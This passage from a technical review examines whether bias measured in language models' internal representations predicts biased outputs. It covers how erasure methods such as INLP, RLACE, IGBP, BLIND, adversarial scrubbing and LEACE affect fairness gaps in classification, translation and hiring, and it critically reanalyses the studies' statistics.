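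Across the eight models, the strength of the association and the effect on decisions correlated at only 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to reliably detect even a fairly strong relationship, and the effects on decisions were close to zero in most of them, which left little variation to predict. The models also had clear evidence of the applicants' merits, and surnames might matter more without it. Abdullah X measured associations by asking the models, so the result is not direct evidence about their internal vectors. But it shows the same gap between what a model can infer about a person and what it does with the inference.

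Other work on prompting finds a closer relationship. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that earlier studies found weak correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic bias after fine-tuning and stronger ones under prompting. *Bias after Prompting* suggests that earlier studies may have missed a link because they measured the two kinds of bias with different metrics. It applies one metric to both and finds that bias can carry over from pre-trained models to later tasks. A shared metric makes the comparison fairer, but it has to work on outputs, so the result doesn't show that a probe of internal vectors would predict bias in those tasks equally well.

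#### Changes in internal associations

The most encouraging results come from comparing a model with its own earlier version. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, measured whether fine-tuning moves sentences about a social group closer to negative descriptions, such as "This person is unreliable". Fine-tuning rearranges the whole vector space, so they didn't compare vectors directly. They described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed neutral sentences, which gives coordinates with the same meaning in both versions. The score for a group is

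$$B=\operatorname*{mean}_{s}\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{n}d(s,n)-\operatorname*{mean}_{p}d(s,p)\Big]$$

where *s* runs over sentences about the group, *n* over negative descriptions, *p* over positive ones, and *d* is the distance in the new coordinates. If *B* falls after fine-tuning, the group has moved towards the negative descriptions.

The researchers tested three model families (Llama, Mistral and Gemma) on three benchmarks of harmful, stereotyped or toxic outputs, each with two kinds of fine-tuning. The change in *B* correlated with the change in output bias in 15 of the 18 combinations. The strongest correlation had an absolute value of 0.84. Gemma had the weakest correlations throughout, including −0.04 on one benchmark when they trained only a small set of added weights.

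These correlations rest on less variety than they seem to. For each model and kind of fine-tuning, Jeliński and colleagues trained one version on harmful data and one on harmless data, then blended the two in different proportions to get seven versions. More harmful training data shifts both the vectors and the outputs, so the two will tend to change together as the proportion changes. The four debiasing strategies of Orgad and colleagues had the same problem. It remains to be seen whether the score would detect bias that arises in other ways, such as a side effect of training on medical texts.

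Results can also depend heavily on the output metric. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, developed BiasLens, which finds a direction in a model's vector space for each concept. Its bias score for "doctor" is the difference between how closely that direction aligns with "male" and with "female":

$$S=\big|\cos(\vec{C}_{\text{doctor}},\vec{C}_{\text{male}})-\cos(\vec{C}_{\text{doctor}},\vec{C}_{\text{female}})\big|$$

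The reported rank correlation with established bias metrics is above 0.85, but some individual results are lower. For the difference in F1, the correlations were 0.94 for each of two versions of Gemma 2 and 0.71 for Llama 3.1. For the three other output metrics, they ranged from 0.14 to 0.89 in the Gemma models and from −0.94 to 1.00 in Llama. All these values are consistent with Spearman correlations over just six items, and with six items a correlation must reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% test. Only five of the twelve correlations are that strong in either direction, and one of those five has the wrong sign.

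## What happens to fairness when demographic information is removed

The regressions can't show whether extractable gender information causes unequal treatment. A more direct test is to delete the information from a model's representations and measure the outputs again. If the gaps between groups come from a classification layer that uses the information, deleting it should shrink them.

### Deleting the directions that a probe uses

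A linear probe predicts gender from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. Its weights form a vector *w*, and only a representation's position along the direction of *w* affects the prediction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which subtracts that component from each representation *x*:

$$x' = x-\frac{x\cdot w}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

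With *w* = (3, 4) and *x* = (2, 1), *x*·*w* is 10 and *w*·*w* is 25, so INLP subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. It is also 0 for everyone else, so this probe can no longer distinguish between demographic groups.

A new probe can usually find another direction that partly reveals gender. INLP deletes that direction as well and repeats the process until linear probes do no better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues then retrain the classification layer on the altered representations. For biographies, they train each probe on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation, because a probe can still detect gender among nurses, for example, even when it can't be detected across the whole dataset.

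INLP removes one dimension per round, and it was run for 300 rounds on BERT, whose representations have 768 dimensions. RLACE, which Shauli Ravfogel and others published in 2022, deletes a small, preset number of directions. It alternates between training a linear probe and adjusting which directions to delete, until the probe fails. A single deletion may be enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection based on the groups' averages blocks linear probes about as well as many rounds of INLP and disturbs the remaining information less.

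INLP reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 18.4 to 9.5 points on biographies encoded with a frozen BERT model. Both figures are root mean squares over the 28 occupations, which gives large gaps extra weight. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.88 to 0.47, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on tweets. The classifier had to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the protected attribute was whether it was in African American or Standard American English, a rough proxy for race. They varied how strongly the two were linked:

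| Share of positive tweets in African American English | Gap without INLP | Gap with INLP | Accuracy without INLP | Accuracy with INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 16 | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 29 | 22 | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 38 | 24 | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 45 | 15 | 84% | 67% |

INLP helped most where race was most useful for predicting sentiment. At 50%, race did not help predict sentiment, but there was still a gap of 19 points, and INLP removed little of it. The encoder may represent sentiment less well in one dialect, and removing race information can't fix that.

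The classifier probably loses accuracy at 80% partly because it can no longer use race as a shortcut, which the method is meant to prevent. The deleted directions probably also contained information about sentiment, since the classifier's accuracy is 8 points below what INLP achieved on the balanced data.

### Race in tweets and gender in biographies

*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) compares INLP and RLACE on fine-tuned models, using test sets balanced within each answer. The table shows the results for BERT. Its last three rows cover the paper's own methods and a control, described further below.

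| Method | Race gap, sentiment | Accuracy, sentiment | Gender gap, occupation | Sufficiency, occupation | Accuracy, occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 77.9% | 13.6 | 1.56 | 86.4% |
| INLP | 19.6 | 75.6% | 13.1 | 1.22 | 85.3% |
| RLACE | 14.2 | 73.5% | 13.1 | 1.41 | 86.6% |
| Deleting gendered words | – | – | 12.3 | 0.90 | 86.3% |
| Reweighting with demographic labels | 12.4 | 76.2% | 12.2 | 0.71 | 83.4% |
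| BLIND | 24.0 | 76.1% | 13.7 | 1.10 | 82.6% |
| Control for BLIND | 25.3 | 78.0% | 14.0 | 1.60 | 86.4% |

RLACE almost halved the race gap in sentiment prediction but reduced the gender gap in occupation prediction by only half a point, which was not statistically significant. Part of the difference may be because sentiment has two possible answers here and occupation has 28. Under certain assumptions, when linear probes can't recover an attribute, a linear layer with two possible answers can't reveal it either, but this guarantee doesn't hold for more than two.

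Orgad and Belinkov suggest that earlier studies of INLP and RLACE found larger improvements on biographies because those studies used unbalanced test sets. Fine-tuning probably matters as well. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) applied INLP to RoBERTa using the same split of the biographies throughout. The gap fell from 19.3 to 10.7 points with a frozen pre-trained encoder, but only from 14.6 to 14.2 with a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning may already have built gender into the encoder's representation of occupations, for example by moving a male nurse's biography closer to those of physicians, and deleting the gender direction afterwards would not reverse that.

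A smaller gap is also not an improvement if the classifier has stopped working, because random guessing treats all groups equally. With DeBERTa, INLP lowered the race gap from 27.0 to 8.6 points, but average accuracy fell from 77.5% to 63.3%. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 points over five runs, so some runs must have come close to guessing.

### Removing what nonlinear probes can read

INLP and RLACE leave a lot of information behind. After INLP, a linear classifier could no longer tell male-biased from female-biased word vectors, but a small neural network still got 85% right. Iskander and colleagues therefore developed Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP), which replaces INLP's linear probe with a neural network *f*. The method moves each representation to approximately the point where the network considers both genders equally likely:

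$$x'=x-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is positive for one gender and negative for the other, and the gradient ∇*f*(*x*) is the direction in which it increases fastest. With a linear probe, the formula reduces to INLP's. As in INLP, the researchers repeat the step, training a new network each time.

The study measured both the compression rate, *C*, and the output gap, so it is the closest thing to a causal test of the link between them. The table covers fine-tuned BERT on biographies and a frozen encoder on the dialect tweets. Kernel erasure extends RLACE to certain nonlinear patterns.

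| Method | Biographies: *C* | Biographies: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Tweets: *C* | Tweets: gap | Tweets: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.58 | 13.5 | 85.2% | 2.14 | 30.2 | 73.9% |
| INLP | 6.01 | 12.7 | 85.1% | 1.63 | 17.6 | 69.6% |
| RLACE | 8.87 | 12.9 | 85.1% | 1.62 | 13.5 | 73.0% |
| Kernel erasure | 9.43 | 12.8 | 84.9% | 2.12 | 29.3 | 72.9% |
| IGBP | 1.54 | 9.6 | 83.7% | 1.43 | 9.2 | 72.9% |

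In both datasets, the method that lowered *C* the most also reduced the gap the most. A linear fit to the five rows has an R² of 0.79 for biographies and 0.98 for tweets. In three further tests on biographies, using frozen BERT, frozen RoBERTa and fine-tuned RoBERTa, R² ranges from 0.74 to 0.97.

For biographies, the pattern is clearer in bits per label. INLP cut *C* by more than half, but this raised the bits per label only from 0.07 to 0.17, and a layer could still use gender almost as easily as before. IGBP raised them to 0.65. On this scale R² is 0.99, although IGBP is so far from the other methods that it largely determines the fitted line.

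The compression rates reported after IGBP are probably too high. On biographies, a nonlinear probe still predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time. A probe with that accuracy and equal confidence in every prediction would need 0.93 bits per label, which gives a *C* of 1.08 instead of 1.54. The earlier studies may have confused natural and base-2 logarithms, and the same mistake here would explain the difference, since 1.54 × ln 2 is 1.07. IGBP may therefore have removed nearly all the extractable gender information, but a gap of 9.6 points remained.

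### Fair outputs without removal, and removal without fair outputs

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022), Shen, Han and colleagues used a wider range of methods and reached a much more negative conclusion. They trained classifiers on frozen encoders (DeepMoji for tweets and BERT for biographies) and measured leakage, which is how accurately a neural network could recover race or gender from the classifier's final representations. Lower numbers are better in every column of this table.

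| Method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: gap | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| FairBatch | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Equalizing loss between groups | 85.7% | 9.9 | 97.2% | 11.6 |
| Gate | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive, across all answers | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
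| Contrastive, within each answer | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |

Gate is the clearest evidence that fair outputs don't require removing demographic information. It gives the classifier each person's group label and trains on balanced data so the label isn't a useful shortcut. Leakage was 100%, yet the gaps between groups were among the smallest, and accuracy was the highest of all the methods on both datasets. A classifier that has the label can correct for differences in how the two groups write. FairBatch, which adjusts how often each group appears in training until the errors even out, also left leakage almost unchanged.

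Contrastive methods can remove demographic information without making a model fairer. They pull together the representations of texts with the same answer and mix those of different groups. On biographies, the version that works across all answers reduced leakage by almost 22 points, but the gender gap grew slightly. Shen and colleagues suspect that contrastive training struggles with as many as 28 occupations. In tests with fewer occupations, it compared better with the other methods.

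The study reports a correlation between fair representations and fair outputs of 0.07 for tweets and −0.22 for biographies, whereas a strong positive correlation would support a link. It calculated these values by fitting a normal distribution to the five runs of each method and drawing 20,000 artificial points for each family of methods, which adds no real observations. With eight methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to pass the usual 5% test, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. Leakage is also measured as accuracy, and five of the eight values for biographies lie between 97% and 100%, where codelength could reveal larger differences.

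The results of Iskander and colleagues are compatible with these findings. Their methods are all designed to delete demographic information, so they differ mainly in how much they leave for the classification layer. FairBatch and Gate instead change how useful the information is during training. The same distinction explained why subsampling made the RoBERTa classifiers fairer with little change in *C*.

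### Giving less weight to easy examples

Most of these methods need a race or gender label for every training example. BLIND ("bias removal with no demographics") needs only the correct answers for the task. Orgad and Belinkov add a second classifier that uses the main model's representation of a text to predict whether the main model will get the answer right. They reason that if this prediction is easy, the main model is probably relying on a simple shortcut, such as a word that signals gender. BLIND therefore gives these examples less weight in training.

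The weight uses the same formula as debiased focal loss in the language inference experiments, and *γ* again sets the strength. The probability in the formula is now the one the second classifier gave to the actual outcome, success or failure. To choose the settings without demographic labels, the researchers take the strongest version that keeps at least 95% of the best accuracy. They still recommend collecting a small labelled set to check the result, because remaining bias is harder to notice without one.

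On biographies with BERT, BLIND improved sufficiency from 1.56 to 1.10, more than INLP or RLACE did. It also lowered the correlation between the gender gaps and the share of women from 0.81 to 0.69, but the size of the gender gap didn't improve, and accuracy fell by almost 4 points.

The benefit for race is doubtful. BLIND reduced the race gap significantly compared with ordinary fine-tuning, from 26.7 to 24.0 points with BERT and from 27.0 to 24.3 with DeBERTa. But a control whose second classifier learned random labels had gaps of 25.3 and 24.3 points, so BLIND was barely better than the control with BERT and no better with DeBERTa. These figures are from the appendix. The main text gives 48.0 for the BERT control, which doesn't fit its other results.

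The second classifier may not be detecting shortcuts specifically. With BERT, it was right 85% of the time for occupations and 76% for sentiment. Always predicting that the main model would succeed would score about 83% and 76%, because that is the main model's accuracy. For occupations, the classifier correctly identified 95% of the main model's successes but only 33% of its failures. In practice, BLIND mostly reduces the weight of examples that the main model already gets right. The related method that predicts race or gender instead of success, and gives less weight to examples where that is easy, reduced bias more.

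#### How much demographic information remains

Orgad and Belinkov measured the information remaining in BERT for *γ* from 1 to 16, using the same online code, linear probe and data schedule that produced the earlier compression rates for RoBERTa. The compression rate for race and gender tended to fall as *γ* rose, with some noise, even when training used no demographic labels.

Mendelson and Belinkov found the opposite for shortcuts in language inference, although they used the same kind of weighting. The difference may come from what the second classifier predicts. Theirs predicted the task's answer from the shortcut, so the weighting could turn the shortcut into evidence for the opposite answer. A classifier that predicts gender reduces the weight of examples about a female nurse and a female surgeon equally if their gender is equally obvious, so the weighting doesn't make gender more useful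 for the task.

The compression rate may also be lower because the encoder learned less about the texts, which would make gender harder to extract along with everything else. Accuracy tended to fall as *γ* rose, and training could collapse at the highest settings.

### Adversarial scrubbing

Adversarial methods try to remove demographic information during training. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) placed a small network, the scrubber, between BERT and the classification layer. As in the adversarial training that Jin and colleagues used, a second classifier, the discriminator, is trained to predict the protected attribute, here from the scrubber's output. BERT and the scrubber are trained to do the task while making the discriminator's predictions as uncertain as possible.

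Making the discriminator uncertain worked better than penalizing its correct answers. With only two groups, the scrubber learned under the penalty to make the discriminator predict the wrong group. This reversed the sign of the demographic information without removing it, so a new probe could still recover it.

They then trained fresh probes and measured the online codelength. On the dialect tweets, the scrubber raised it from 1.06 to 1.75 bits per race label, and the probe's F1 fell from 81.7 to 58.2. Both changes suggest that race became harder to predict, but the codelengths are oddly high, since uniform guessing would give only 1 bit per label. The probes were probably overconfident, so the codelength partly measures how poorly calibrated they were.

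For gender in biographies, the adversary had almost no effect on codelength, which rose from 0.11 bits per label before fine-tuning to 1.74 after, with or without the adversary. The gender probe's F1 fell slightly with the adversary, from 62.3 to 57.1. The occupation probe reached an F1 of 99.9, far above the accuracy of about 86% in other studies, perhaps because these biographies still contained the job title. If so, BERT could predict occupation without retaining much other information, including gender.

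Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much information a probe can recover but didn't report gaps in the outputs, so their experiments don't establish whether decisions became fairer. Shen and colleagues found that the adversarial method they tested reduced both leakage and gaps.

### Machine translation

A translation model needs some gender information to be fair. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", "her" indicates that the doctor is a woman, so a German translation should use the feminine word for doctor. In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, Iluz, Elazar and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing gender from a translation model's word vectors reduces gender errors. They used 1,584 English sentences that go against gender stereotypes and counted how often the translation kept the person's gender.

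The model stores vectors in three tables: one for words entering the encoder, one for words entering the decoder, and one for choosing the output. The researchers applied INLP, LEACE (a linear method that blocks every linear probe) and Hard-Debiasing, an older method based on word pairs such as "he" and "she". Without debiasing, the model kept the gender in 48.1% of sentences, averaged over German, Hebrew and Russian. The table gives the averages after each method altered one of the tables:

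| Method | Encoder input altered | Decoder input altered | Decoder output altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-Debiasing | 49.6% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| INLP | 43.2% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| LEACE | 43.4% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

LEACE raised accuracy by 5.7 points when applied at the decoder but lowered it by 4.7 points when applied at the encoder. Iluz and colleagues suggest that linear methods work best at the end of the decoder because no nonlinear layers follow.

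The choice of words to alter also mattered. Translation models split rarer words into pieces, and altering every piece in the vocabulary produced garbled translations. Altering only the names of professions worked better, and it worked best when limited to professions that the model stores as a single piece. With the best settings for INLP or Hard-Debiasing, accuracy then rose from 57.7% to 61.9% for German and from 45.6% to 48.4% for Hebrew, but only from 41.0% to 41.2% for Russian. The share of professions stored as one piece was 83% for German, 65% for Hebrew and 59% for Russian, which may explain why the gain was largest for German and smallest for Russian.

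The researchers also checked one configuration of Hard-Debiasing by hand. It changed 184 of the 1,584 translations, and 32% of those changes (about 59 sentences, or 4% of the total) corrected the profession's gender. Hard-Debiasing and LEACE hardly affected the general quality of translations, while INLP made it worse.

### Hiring decisions by large language models

The most favourable results for removal come from hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes tests of commercial and open-weight models that decide which applicants to interview. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, made interview rates differ by up to 12% between racial or gender groups.

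The researchers then used a simple artificial dataset to find directions associated with race and gender in the models' internal vectors, and neutralized those directions while the models made decisions. The differences typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, and the models performed almost as well as before.

This is good evidence that the decisions depended on those directions. Unlike the biography classifiers that used INLP, these models received no further training after the change, so no new layer could learn to use any remaining gender information. They also made a yes-or-no decision rather than choosing among 28 occupations. Both differences make it easier for the change to work, but they don't guarantee it, because many nonlinear layers process the altered vectors.

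An edit that works for hiring could make the same model worse at other tasks. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), a study of Gemma-2, warns that removing demographic features too aggressively could make a model worse at recognizing minority names in translation or search. The demographic attribute may also be correlated with information that the task needs, as race was with sentiment in the skewed tweets. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) cites this as one reason erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". It also warns that erasing too little can create a false sense of protection, a particular danger when developers check only with a linear probe.
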